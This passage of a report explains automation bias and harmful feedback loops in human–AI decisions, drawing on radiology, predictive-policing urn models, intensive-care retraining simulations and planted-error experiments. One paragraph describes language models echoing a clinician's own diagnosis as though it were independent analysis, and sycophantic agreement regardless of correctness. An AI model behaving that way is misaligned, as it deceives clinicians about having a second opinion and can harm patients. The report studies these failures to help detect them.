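# Detecting feedback loops and automation bias in human–AI decision systems

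## How a person and an AI system come to reinforce each other's errors

In a human–AI decision system, software recommends a decision and a person makes it. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, lenders use them to judge loan applications, and police forces use them to decide where to patrol. Organisations keep a person involved largely to catch the software's mistakes, and this safeguard depends on the person and the software making different mistakes. It weakens if the person starts to adopt the software's errors or the software starts to learn the person's, and this can happen while every routine accuracy figure stays level or improves.

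In a clinic that searches chest scans for lung tumours, the decision system has four parts. The case is a patient's scan, together with whether the patient has a tumour, which nobody knows yet. The AI recommendation is a mark around a suspicious area, or no mark. The operator is a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading scans), who looks at the scan and the recommendation and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests or report the scan as clear. The record stores the scan, recommendation and decision. The clinic uses the record both to calculate the AI's accuracy and to train its next version, and this double use causes much of the trouble with feedback.

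The record shows the agreement rate, which is the share of final decisions that match the recommendation for whatever reason, and the number of overrides, which are final decisions that depart from it. It doesn't show adherence, which is the share of cases in which the radiologist copies the recommendation without an independent judgement. A radiologist who studies the scan and agrees with the recommendation leaves the same entry as one who clicks "accept" without studying it.

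### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to assume that nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert, instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from aviation. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied what people do when cockpit computers detect faults and recommend responses. By 1996, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had used "automation bias" in its subtitle. In a study of pilots who flew with computerised displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tied the term to errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

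Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, the AI marks a harmless scar and the radiologist calls the patient in for a biopsy. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the AI leaves a small tumour unmarked and the radiologist reports the scan as clear.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students steered a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the gauges were always right but the aid sometimes wasn't. The students with the aid did better over the whole session, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, against 0.18 in the unaided group. *Automation bias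 in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern among medical students using a simulated prescribing system. Correct alerts reduced their errors, while missing and false alerts led the same students to make more errors than they made with no alerts.

It is less clear why people do this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and combined separate research on automation bias and complacency into a single model based on attention. In this model, complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Lyell and colleagues point out that automation bias also occurs in some single-task settings, and that some people make the error even after looking at all the information that contradicts the recommendation. This matters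 for detecting the bias, because a radiologist can open every image without checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with AI tools and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

### Justified reliance, and the opposite fault

If a clinic's AI is right more often than its radiologists on a certain kind of scan, it is sensible for them to follow it on those scans, and a high agreement rate is desirable. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a system beyond what its capabilities warrant. The paper distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a radiologist with forty scans to read in an hour may follow the AI despite distrusting it.

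People can also rely on AI too little. Older research on automation calls this disuse, and psychologists call it "algorithm aversion" when people ignore accurate recommendations, for instance because they have seen the system make mistakes. A radiologist who dismisses every mark will never make a commission error, but may well miss more tumours than the AI would have missed alone. A clinic that praised its staff for frequent overrides would encourage this behaviour.

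Skitka could cleanly separate justified from unjustified reliance because her gauges were always right and every participant could read them. The clinic has no such gauge, and the radiologist's own reading is fallible, so whether she should have deferred to the AI on a given scan depends on which of them was more likely to be right. To determine that, the clinic needs an independent reference, meaning a judgement of the right answer made without seeing the AI's output or the decision under review. A second radiologist who receives only the scan can provide one. A biopsy is stronger evidence, but the clinic has biopsies only for the patients it called back.

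### Three routes by which an error returns

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes human decisions or data, which then change the system's later output. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) borrows the idea from dynamical systems theory, a branch of applied mathematics in which feedback is often desirable. Feedback can be desirable in the clinic too. When a radiologist overrides an AI's wrong mark and her correction enters the training data, the next version makes that mistake less often. A loop becomes harmful when it carries an error forward, which can happen within one case, through the operator, or through the data.

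Some newer systems are language models that a doctor can talk to, so the doctor and the system can reinforce each other's errors within one case or conversation. Suppose the radiologist types that a shadow looks like an old infection and asks the model for its assessment. If the model agrees that it probably is, the answer looks like a second opinion but may only repeat her own. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) call it content steering when a model's answer includes diagnoses or next steps that the clinician supplied and the model would not have produced alone. They distinguish it from sycophancy, which is agreement with the user regardless of correctness, because borrowed content that looks like independent analysis is harder for the clinician to spot.

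To measure it, they gave eight language models, in 21 configurations, the same published hospital cases twice, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to analyze the case independently. Expert reasoning raised the share of answers containing the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and reasoning that left out the right diagnosis lowered it by 5.4 points. Part of the gain came from models repeating the expert, whose list already contained the answer. These exchanges were simulated, so they establish only the model's half of the loop. In the other half, a doctor takes the model's answer as confirmation and presses the same view harder in her next message. Ibrahim and colleagues expect something like this, arguing that agreeable answers reinforce what users already believe and discourage them from evaluating it.

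Working with an AI for months can make a person less careful and less skilled. A radiologist who has seen the AI get a thousand scans right may search the unmarked parts of the next one less carefully, and skills she no longer uses can fade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This is a single study in a young field, and the report says the findings need further support. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in one instance, from dependency, a lasting habit of substituting the software for one's own judgement. Each can arise alone, but each can also make the other worse. For example, the less a radiologist practises, the harder she finds it to tell when the AI is wrong.

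If the vendor leaves the model unchanged, this route doesn't alter the AI's recommendations. But the clinic is less likely to catch the same wrong recommendation in December than in March, so its decisions get worse. Strictly speaking, the feedback loop is complete only when the altered decisions enter the AI's prompts or training data.

A person and an AI system can reinforce each other's errors through the training data. For example, a radiologist accepts the system's mark around a harmless scar and reports the scan as suspicious. A year later, the clinic trains a new version on data that counts the scar as a tumour, and the new version marks more scars. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, describe a more harmful loop in intensive care. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the doctors believe it and give palliative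 care instead of treatment. The patient dies, and the death enters the data as a correct prediction.

Of these two errors, a second reader can find and correct only the one about the scar, because the scan still shows a scar. The patient in the other example did die, so the record is accurate even though the prediction was wrong. Pagan and colleagues call the process behind the death an outcome feedback loop, in which the decision alters the outcome before anybody observes it. Their example is a lender who charges a supposedly risky borrower a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely.

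Decisions also determine which cases get examined. If the AI leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist also misses it, no biopsy follows, and the scan may enter the training data labelled healthy. Pagan and colleagues find the same selection effect elsewhere: an employer learns about the skills of the candidates it hired, a lender about repayment by the people who received loans, and a policing model about crime in the neighbourhoods that officers patrolled. This particular loop does not exist where cases enter the training data regardless of the decision.

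The feedback loop is even shorter when the AI writes the record itself. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tracked models that write hospital discharge summaries through successive rounds of training on AI-generated text. Physicians who edited the summaries kept about 59% of the text from the first model, which was trained on authentic summaries, and that share fell steeply for later models.

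### Bias without a loop, and a loop without bias

Automation bias is a tendency in a person's decisions, while a feedback loop is a property of the person and the AI system together over time. Either can occur without the other.

Skitka's aid was scripted to miss the same six events whatever the students did, so their behavior could not change its later announcements. Lyell and colleagues also fixed in advance which alerts would be wrong. Participants in both experiments showed plenty of automation bias, but neither experiment contained a feedback loop.

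A feedback loop can form without automation bias. If a lender lets its model decide alone, no operator is there to defer to it, but the model still learns only from the borrowers it accepted. A conscientious operator does not prevent the loop either. A police officer may accurately record every offence she sees, but she still sees offences only where the software sent her. Pagan and colleagues also describe voice assistants that work badly for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using the product, so later training data come from native speakers, and the next model may serve non-native speakers even worse.

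Automation bias and feedback loops need different remedies. Training radiologists to question the AI's marks does little about tumours that no biopsy confirmed. Freezing the model keeps new errors out of it but doesn't make radiologists less deferential. When the two problems occur together, the bias drives the loop. Adam and colleagues simulated the label problem on real intensive care records by recording some of the model's false predictions of death as actual deaths. They varied how often the simulated clinicians adopted those predictions. When clinicians always adopted them, the false positive rate kept rising from one update to the next. It rose considerably more slowly when they were sceptical. The study did not involve a live clinic, so it supports the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

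### Why accuracy reports can miss the problem

Suppose the clinic reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour. The AI marks 40 of the 50, along with 20 healthy scans. The radiologists find two of the ten tumours it missed, dismiss five of the 20 false marks, and follow the AI everywhere else. Their reports list 57 tumours, 55 of which the AI had marked. If the clinic uses the reports as its answer key, it will calculate that the AI finds 96% of tumours, when it actually finds 80%. The radiologists and the AI agree on 99.3% of scans, and eight patients with tumours are recorded as healthy.

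If the radiologists had followed every recommendation, the AI would have scored 100%. The more they defer, the higher the AI scores, a relation that mathematical models of the loop express as a formula. The clinic also cannot tell from these numbers whether its radiologists deferred at all. They may have copied the AI on the eight tumours, or the tumours may have been so faint that radiologists working without the AI would have missed them too. The recorded entries would be the same in both cases.

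Agreement between clinicians and an AI system can hide missed cases, especially when such cases are rare. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which an AI judge, a model that grades another AI system's output, checks clinical notes for safety. The judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes and misses five unsafe ones. With the same 90% agreement, the judge has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 of them, but none if there are only five. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that auditors also review a random sample of the cases on which the judge and clinicians agreed, without seeing the judge's verdict, because both may have made the same error. The same advice applies to the clinic, where a review of overrides alone would not include the eight missing patients.

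Testing a model against correct labels does not help if the clinic summarises the results with the wrong measure. A common one is the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, whatever cut-off the clinic uses. In one of the simulations by Adam and colleagues, the AUC on separate, uncorrupted test cases stayed stable while the false positive rate rose, because the cut-off had moved but the ranking was still intact.

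A clinic can get better evidence by placing seeded cases, which are scans with a known answer, in the workflow to see whether the radiologist catches a wrong recommendation. It can also keep a holdout, a random sample of scans that radiologists decide without the AI's output. A monitor that uses this evidence will still make mistakes. A false alarm is one raised when no loop or over-reliance is present, and a missed detection is a real problem that sets off no alarm. Detection delay is the time or number of cases between the start of the problem and the alarm. Each scan read in that interval can carry the error into a patient's treatment and into the next training set.

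## Mathematical models of the loop and the traces they predict

In the clinic example, the AI found 80% of tumours but scored 96% against the radiologists' reports. One short formula shows how this gap depends on copying, and another shows when copying lets an error grow from one version of the AI to the next. Both are illustrations made for this report, with invented numbers and simplifying assumptions. Researchers have published fuller models of policing, house prices, recommendations and intensive care.

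### How copying inflates measured accuracy

Suppose every scan calls for one of two answers, "call back" or "clear". The AI gives the right answer with probability p, and a radiologist working without it gives the right answer with probability q. She copies the AI with probability a, called the adherence, and otherwise reads the scan as if the AI weren't there. The formula assumes that their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to misread a scan the AI got wrong than any other scan. It also assumes that she copies at random, no more often on hard scans than on easy ones.

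When she copies, her report always matches the AI. When she reads for herself, it matches if both are right, which has probability pq, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). (With only two options, two wrong answers are the same answer.) The reports therefore agree with the AI at the rate

a + (1 − a)[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

and the reports themselves are right at the rate ap + (1 − a)q. With p = 0.80 and q = 0.85, this gives:

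| Adherence (a) | AI's accuracy as measured against the reports | AI's true accuracy | Accuracy of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| 0.9 | 0.971 | 0.80 | 0.805 |

With no copying, the measured accuracy is too low because the radiologist's own mistakes count against the AI. It rises with adherence, equals the true accuracy when a is about 0.31, and is too high at higher values of a.

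Between the first row and the last, measured accuracy rises by 26 percentage points, while the accuracy of the reports falls by only 4.5. Copying is therefore much easier to see in the agreement rate than in the accuracy of the reports. If the AI were better than the radiologist (p greater than q), copying would make the reports more accurate, and measured accuracy would still rise towards 100%. The clinic therefore can't tell from a high agreement rate whether copying is making its reports more or less accurate.

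Using the formula to estimate adherence from the agreement rate requires knowing how often the AI and the radiologist would agree without any copying, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that their errors are independent. Suppose instead that the AI misreads every scan that the radiologist misreads. They would then agree on 95% of scans without copying, since both are right on 80% and both wrong on 15%. An observed agreement rate of 97.1% would imply an adherence of 0.42, rather than the 0.9 implied by independent errors. Real errors probably overlap to some degree, because faint tumours are hard for everyone. A holdout would let the clinic measure the agreement rate without copying instead of assuming it.

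### When an error grows from one version to the next

Suppose the clinic now retrains the AI on its reports. Let b be the AI's bias, meaning the extra callbacks it recommends as a share of all scans, so b = 0.03 means three unnecessary callbacks per 100 scans. Let b(human) be the same share for radiologists working alone. If radiologists copy the AI with probability a, the bias in the reports is a·b + (1 − a)·b(human). This example assumes that each new version trains only on the latest reports, that a and b(human) stay constant, and that nothing else changes.

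If retraining simply reproduces the bias in the reports, then

b(next) = a·b + (1 − a)·b(human)

and the difference between the AI's bias and the radiologists' bias shrinks by the factor a at every update. Take an AI that starts with a bias of 0.20 and radiologists with a bias of 0.03. With a = 0.5, ten updates bring the AI almost exactly to 0.03. With a = 0.9, it is still at about 0.09 after ten updates. With a = 1 it never improves. So copying slows the correction of an error, and total copying prevents it, but copying alone doesn't make the error grow.

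Growth needs a further ingredient, which is a model that exaggerates the pattern in its training data. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, describe an extreme case: if one label dominates the training data, a classifier that always picks the likeliest label gives that label to every new example. Suppose that retraining multiplies the bias in the reports by a factor g. Then

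b(next) = g[a·b + (1 − a)·b(human)]

If g·a is below 1, the bias settles at g(1 − a)·b(human)/(1 − g·a). If g·a exceeds 1, each update adds more bias than the last, and the bias grows without limit. With g = 1.5, this happens when adherence is above two thirds. In the table, the AI and the radiologists both start with a bias of 0.03.

| Updates | AI's bias with a = 0.5 | AI's bias with a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
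| 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.113 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.219 |

With a = 0.5 the bias settles at 0.09, three times the radiologists' own, but with a = 0.7 it never settles. A real clinic can't call back more than 100% of its patients, so "runs away" means that the bias grows until something outside the formula stops it. After two updates, the biases of the stable and unstable clinics differ by half a percentage point, so a monitor that tracked only the size of the bias would struggle to tell them apart in time.

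*Data Feedback Loops* (2022), a study of models whose past outputs enter their future training data, found that retraining can make a model both more useful and more biased. Its condition for stability is consistent calibration, which roughly means that the model gives each answer as often as that answer is correct. In the formula above, this corresponds to a g close to 1. In experiments with images and text, models that behaved as if they sampled answers in proportion to their probability were often better calibrated and more stable.

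### Policing

The retraining formula covers only one way a decision can feed back into the system. Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops into five types according to what the decision alters: who enters the system (sampling), what those people are like (individual), what the system observes about them (feature), the data that train the model (ML model), or the outcome itself (outcome). For example, a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score, which is a feature loop even if she is no more reliable than before.

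Predictive policing is the standard example of a feedback loop through training data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), the best-known mathematical treatment, models the software's estimate of crime as an urn of coloured balls.

In one model, a police force has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. The software uses an urn containing red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day it draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. It adds another ball of that colour only if she discovers a crime there. The force wants each neighbourhood's share of patrols to equal its share of crime. The model assumes the best case for the software, in which the officer discovers crime at the true rate wherever she goes.

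Even if the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols between them is random rather than even. It is drawn from a beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With one red and one black ball, every split is equally likely. The split can become uneven because an officer sent by chance to one neighbourhood early on finds crime there, and the software has no observations from the other neighbourhood to set against it.

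A small real difference between the crime rates in A and B makes the problem worse. Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. When the urn is evenly mixed, 11 of every 21 new balls are black on average, or 52.4%. The urn's share of black balls rises, so the officer visits B more often. Once the urn is 60% black, about 62% of new balls are black. Black balls always make up a larger share of the new balls than of the urn, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of patrols sent to B tends to 100%.

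Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the loop without removing it. They ran the urn on estimated rates of drug use in Oakland, California, taken from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Of the two regions with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the urn used only crimes that officers had discovered, that region received every patrol. When reports and discoveries had equal weight, the error was much smaller, and their equation predicts that the region's share settles at about 60%.

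Their correction is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. When the true crime rates are equal, officers find nine crimes in A for every one in B. On average, 0.9 remains from each after discarding, so the recorded rates are equal too. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to groups they sampled more heavily.

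The correction changes only the data that enter the software, so a police force could apply it to a product whose workings it can't inspect. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a commercial system that models crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, the ordinary version's predictions swung widely and didn't settle on the correct split. With the correction, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split.

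The method works only if the force knows how likely it was to patrol each neighbourhood and that probability is never zero, because no weighting can recover crimes from a place where nobody looked. The clinic has the same problem with unmarked scans that never lead to a biopsy. Ensign and colleagues also warn that the correction may fail if discovered and reported crimes don't follow the true rates, and they cite considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime.

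### Following a prediction loosely or closely

Someone who sets a price can start from a predicted price and adjust it slightly, whereas the radiologist in the illustrations either copies the AI or ignores it. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) studies this in a simulated housing market, where a model predicts prices and then learns from sales that its predictions influenced. In this line of work, automation bias has two components, usage (how often people use the prediction) and adherence (how closely they then follow it). A positive feedback loop arises when usage is high and people follow the predictions closely.

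Veprikov and colleagues turned the idea into a dynamical system, a rule that takes the state of the data at one step and gives the state at the next. Their simulation starts with 2,000 artificial examples and a model that predicts a number for each. Every step replaces one example. The new example's number is chosen by a simulated user with probability equal to the usage, and is the true number otherwise. The user's choices are scattered around the model's prediction. From time to time, the model retrains on the mixture. Veprikov and colleagues call the amount of scatter "adherence", but "scatter" is clearer because a lower value means the user follows the prediction more closely. With zero scatter, usage is the same as the adherence a in the formulas above.

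The difference between the recorded numbers and the model's predictions is the quantity to watch. With full usage and no scatter, it shrank towards zero, and the model appeared to become perfect because it was predicting its own earlier output. With full usage and a high scatter of 3, the difference grew steadily. With 10% usage and a scatter of 0.9, it hardly changed.

Veprikov and colleagues prove conditions under which the two extreme results must follow. They bound the distribution of the differences at each step with a curve whose width depends on a scaling factor. The distribution collapses into a spike at zero if the factor grows without limit, and spreads out until no particular value is likely if the factor falls to zero. They also show that the logarithm of the factor is a straight line over time when the system works by the same rule at every step and follows this scaling exactly.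 A monitor could then, in principle, extrapolate from a short stretch of data. The simulations, which used only artificial data and simple linear models, supported this only partly, since some runs with an unchanging rule produced two straight segments instead of one.

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, found that random disagreement by users did not prevent feedback loops in their model. In the model, a user's interest in an item rises slightly after she responds to it and falls slightly after she ignores it. They define a feedback loop as a drift in interests, without limit, from where they began. Adding random noise that averaged zero slowed the drift but did not stop it, even when the system chose its recommendations at random.

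Resetting interests did limit their growth. If an interest has a 1% chance at each step of returning to a fresh starting value, Khritankov and Pilkevich's formula caps its expected size at about 0.5, on a scale where interests begin between −1 and 1. The clinic's nearest equivalent would be to retrain periodically on labels the AI had not influenced, although the paper studied only recommendations. Its parameters were also assumed, and Khritankov and Pilkevich say that researchers still need to estimate them from real users' behaviour.

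Knowing about the loop may not be enough to escape it. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) considers a hypothetical seller who understands the feedback and can work out the model's true error. Such sellers rely less on the predicted price, and the loop stops reinforcing itself, but they still accept some inflated error. Each would prefer the platform to hide its predictions for every other home, which would keep the data clean, but none gains from hiding her own home's prediction.

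### Intensive care

Adam and colleagues ran simulations in which false predictions of death could enter the record as real deaths. They used data from 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. They did not change the recorded outcome for deaths the model missed, reasoning that a patient who would have died despite treatment would also die without it.

The simulations record a death whenever a clinician adopts a false prediction of death, which is a severe rule. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, a model with a false positive rate of 20%, the starting point for many of the simulations, wrongly predicts death for 180 of the 900 survivors. If clinicians always adopt its predictions, the record shows 280 deaths. A hospital would almost certainly notice its death rate nearly tripling, even without a statistical monitor. Adam and colleagues describe their work as a worst-case analysis,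 and its results are more reliable for the direction of the damage than for its size.

Within those limits, the simulations show a dilemma about updating. A model that the hospital kept updating performed much better than one trained only once, on the earliest records, when there was no feedback, but worse when there was. Earlier research had recommended retraining on the most recent year of data because that lets a model adapt quickly when a hospital changes its record system, but under feedback this was one of the worst updating methods. Retraining on all the data slowed the damage because the original, uncorrupted labels stayed in the training set.

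Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, extended the simulations to data on income and credit risk. They use "error amplification" for a model that gets worse because its own predictions have corrupted its training data. Veprikov and colleagues use the same term for growing differences between the predictions and the record. This can confuse a reader looking for a warning sign, because amplification in Adam's sense can make the recorded errors shrink. Adam and colleagues note that a deteriorating model can seem stable or improved when it is scored against the corrupted labels.

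In the simulations, many small updates did no more harm than a few large ones when developers kept all their old data, but much more harm when they discarded it. More flexible models deteriorated faster when the initial false positive rate was high, since they could fit the false labels more closely. A network with four hidden layers outperformed a simple logistic regression when there was no feedback and enough data, but did worse when there was feedback.

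In simulations by Adam and colleagues, human correction helped more than the number of errors it removed would suggest. They compared a model with a 20% false positive rate, half of whose errors reached the record, with a model with a 10% rate, all of whose errors did. Both corrupted about the same number of labels at the first update, but the model with human correction deteriorated considerably less. The simulated correction removed errors at random, including those about which the model was most confident, whereas a stricter cut-off removes only borderline errors. Real clinicians may not overrule an AI as readily when it is confident.

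False labels are difficult to find once they are in the data. Several methods could find randomly wrong labels in the income data, but they did worse on labels that a feedback loop had corrupted. On the credit data, none of them found the loop's errors more often than chance. Discarding every new case the model had predicted as positive worked best in both studies by Adam and colleagues, although it also throws away correct labels. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, similarly suggests that, for a model in clinical use, removing outcomes the model may have influenced may help to limit contamination.

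A useful prediction can also bias the next version of a model, in the opposite direction. Suppose an AI correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate, and the doctors treat her in time. The record then shows a high-risk patient who stayed well. A new version trained on such records could learn that these patients are safe and stop warning about them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this case and finds that the old score's influence on treatment leaves the new score miscalibrated, meaning its stated risks no longer match the real ones.

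### The traces in a clinic's data

The clearest trace is that the AI's accuracy rises when measured against the clinic's reports but stays level or falls when measured against an independent reference. A rise against the reports alone is weak evidence, since it would also occur if the vendor had improved the AI or the clinic had started to receive easier scans. For numerical predictions, the equivalent trace is a shrinking difference between the predicted and recorded values, without a matching improvement on independently checked cases.

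A loop that runs through false positives should also raise the share of positive cases in the record and the false positive rate on clean test data, while the AUC may barely change. But a real increase in disease also raises the share of positives in the record. Adam and colleagues propose testing for a significant rise after deployment in the share of recorded positives that the model had predicted. If doctors act on correct warnings and prevent the outcome, however, recorded positives should fall and the AI should appear to get worse. A monitor that flagged only increases would miss this effect.

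The urn model predicts that two clinics with similar patients and the same software could diverge because of chance differences in their early cases, as each accumulates records that support its own habits. This pattern is visible only when sites are compared, and it may also reflect differences between the sites that nobody recorded. Within one site, the model predicts that biopsies or patrols will cluster in the places the software already recommends, more than residents' reports or other outside evidence would justify.

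Timing can help distinguish automation bias from a retraining feedback loop. If radiologists become more deferential while the AI stays the same, their agreement with it should rise between updates. If the AI is learning from corrupted reports, its answers to a fixed set of test scans should change only when a new version arrives, and the change should be larger where radiologists follow the AI more often. Researchers can test for these patterns in outcomes and training data, but each test needs a comparison that an ordinary accuracy report doesn't contain.

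### What simulated operators leave out

None of these studies measured how real people respond to a recommendation. Ensign and colleagues assumed that the officer goes wherever the software sends her and records what she finds without error. Veprikov and colleagues drew the user's number from a bell curve around the prediction. Adam and colleagues set the clinician's trust by hand in their first study, and in most of the second they assumed that every false positive entered the record. The results show what would follow from a given level of copying, but they can't show that any workplace has that level.

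The simulations also give some operators information that real ones lack. In one by Adam and colleagues, the clinician trusts the model less as its false positive rate rises, which slowed the loop for one type of model. The simulation calculated that rate from clean training data because the newer data were already corrupted. A real clinician would have to notice the errors herself, among patients whose records make those errors look correct. Even with clean data, adjusting trust this way failed for another type of model, whose shifting cut-off made it look better on the training data and so increased the clinician's trust.

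Both formulas above assume that the radiologists' unaided judgement stays constant, but in controlled experiments people have adopted and amplified a system's bias. The formulas also treat adherence as one number, though a radiologist may copy the AI on almost every faint shadow and on hardly any obvious tumour. Suppose her scans are split evenly between two kinds, each with its own bias, and she copies the AI on 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. Her average adherence is 0.5, at which the retraining formula with g = 1.5 predicts stability. But for the scans on which she usually copies the AI, g·a is 1.35, so the bias keeps growing.

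## Controlled experiments on deference and on bias that grows with use

The formulas for the loop take adherence as an input. Researchers can measure how people respond to advice by having them work with a system whose mistakes are planned in advance. They then know the correct answer to every case, the system's recommendation and the person's decision.

### Wrong advice planted in single decisions

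Ordinary records don't reveal commission errors, but researchers can measure them by planting wrong advice. They take cases with known answers, make the system recommend something else on some of them, and count how many participants follow it. Seeded cases apply the same method in working systems. The count needs to be compared with the mistakes people make without advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category, but the researchers had scripted the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

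| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists then got more than half of the mammograms wrong. A hospital that measured accuracy only while its AI was working properly could not have told which radiologists would cope when it failed.

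The 60-point difference for inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points if they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly unaided, but by only about 10 points if they would have rated 30% correctly. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured unaided performance, according to the trade news site Diagnostic Imaging.

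*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes this comparison for a different task. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI system and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the AI but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3% with and without the AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

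Lyell and colleagues also included a condition without support in their experiment on electronic prescribing. Each of the 120 medical students worked through nine invented patient cases, each with one medicine that was clearly unsafe for the patient. In three cases the students had no alerts, and in another three an alert correctly identified the unsafe medicine. In the remaining three, the system gave no alert for the unsafe medicine and a false alert for a safe one.

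| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students prescribed the unsafe medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students left out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Subtracting the first column from the third gives the errors due to the faulty system, 28.7 points for omission and 56.9 for commission. The students made these errors even though the researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and given them a drug reference to check. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made a difference. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the complicated cases weren't much harder, since students without alerts missed about half of the unsafe medicines in both simple and complicated cases.

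Despite these figures, students may still do better with alerts than without them. Suppose a system fails to flag a share x of the unsafe medicines, and students respond as they did in the experiment. They will miss 77.8% of the unsafe medicines it fails to flag and 8.3% of those it flags. Overall, they will miss less than the 49.1% they miss without alerts as long as x is below about 0.59. The calculation ignores false alerts and assumes that students would trust a bad system as much as a good one, which is doubtful. But it shows that severe automation bias can occur with a system that prevents more errors than it causes. Experiments with planted errors measure how much damage a failure does, but a hospital also needs to know how often failures happen.

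Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, separated automation bias from other errors by comparing each expert's estimates with and without AI advice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then again, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. They counted an error as automation bias only when an expert had been right alone and changed to a wrong answer after inaccurate AI advice, which researchers call a negative consultation. This measure leaves out images that the expert would have misjudged anyway.

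The rate of negative consultations was about 7%, although the AI made the experts more accurate overall. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review that found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. The pathologists weren't necessarily more resistant to bad advice than the radiologists in the mammography experiment, because Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating on a case with a wrong suggestion, including those the radiologist would have got wrong alone. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, since people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, won't always give the same answer.

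Counting reversals works well for yes-or-no decisions but misses partial influence on a numerical estimate. For this, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

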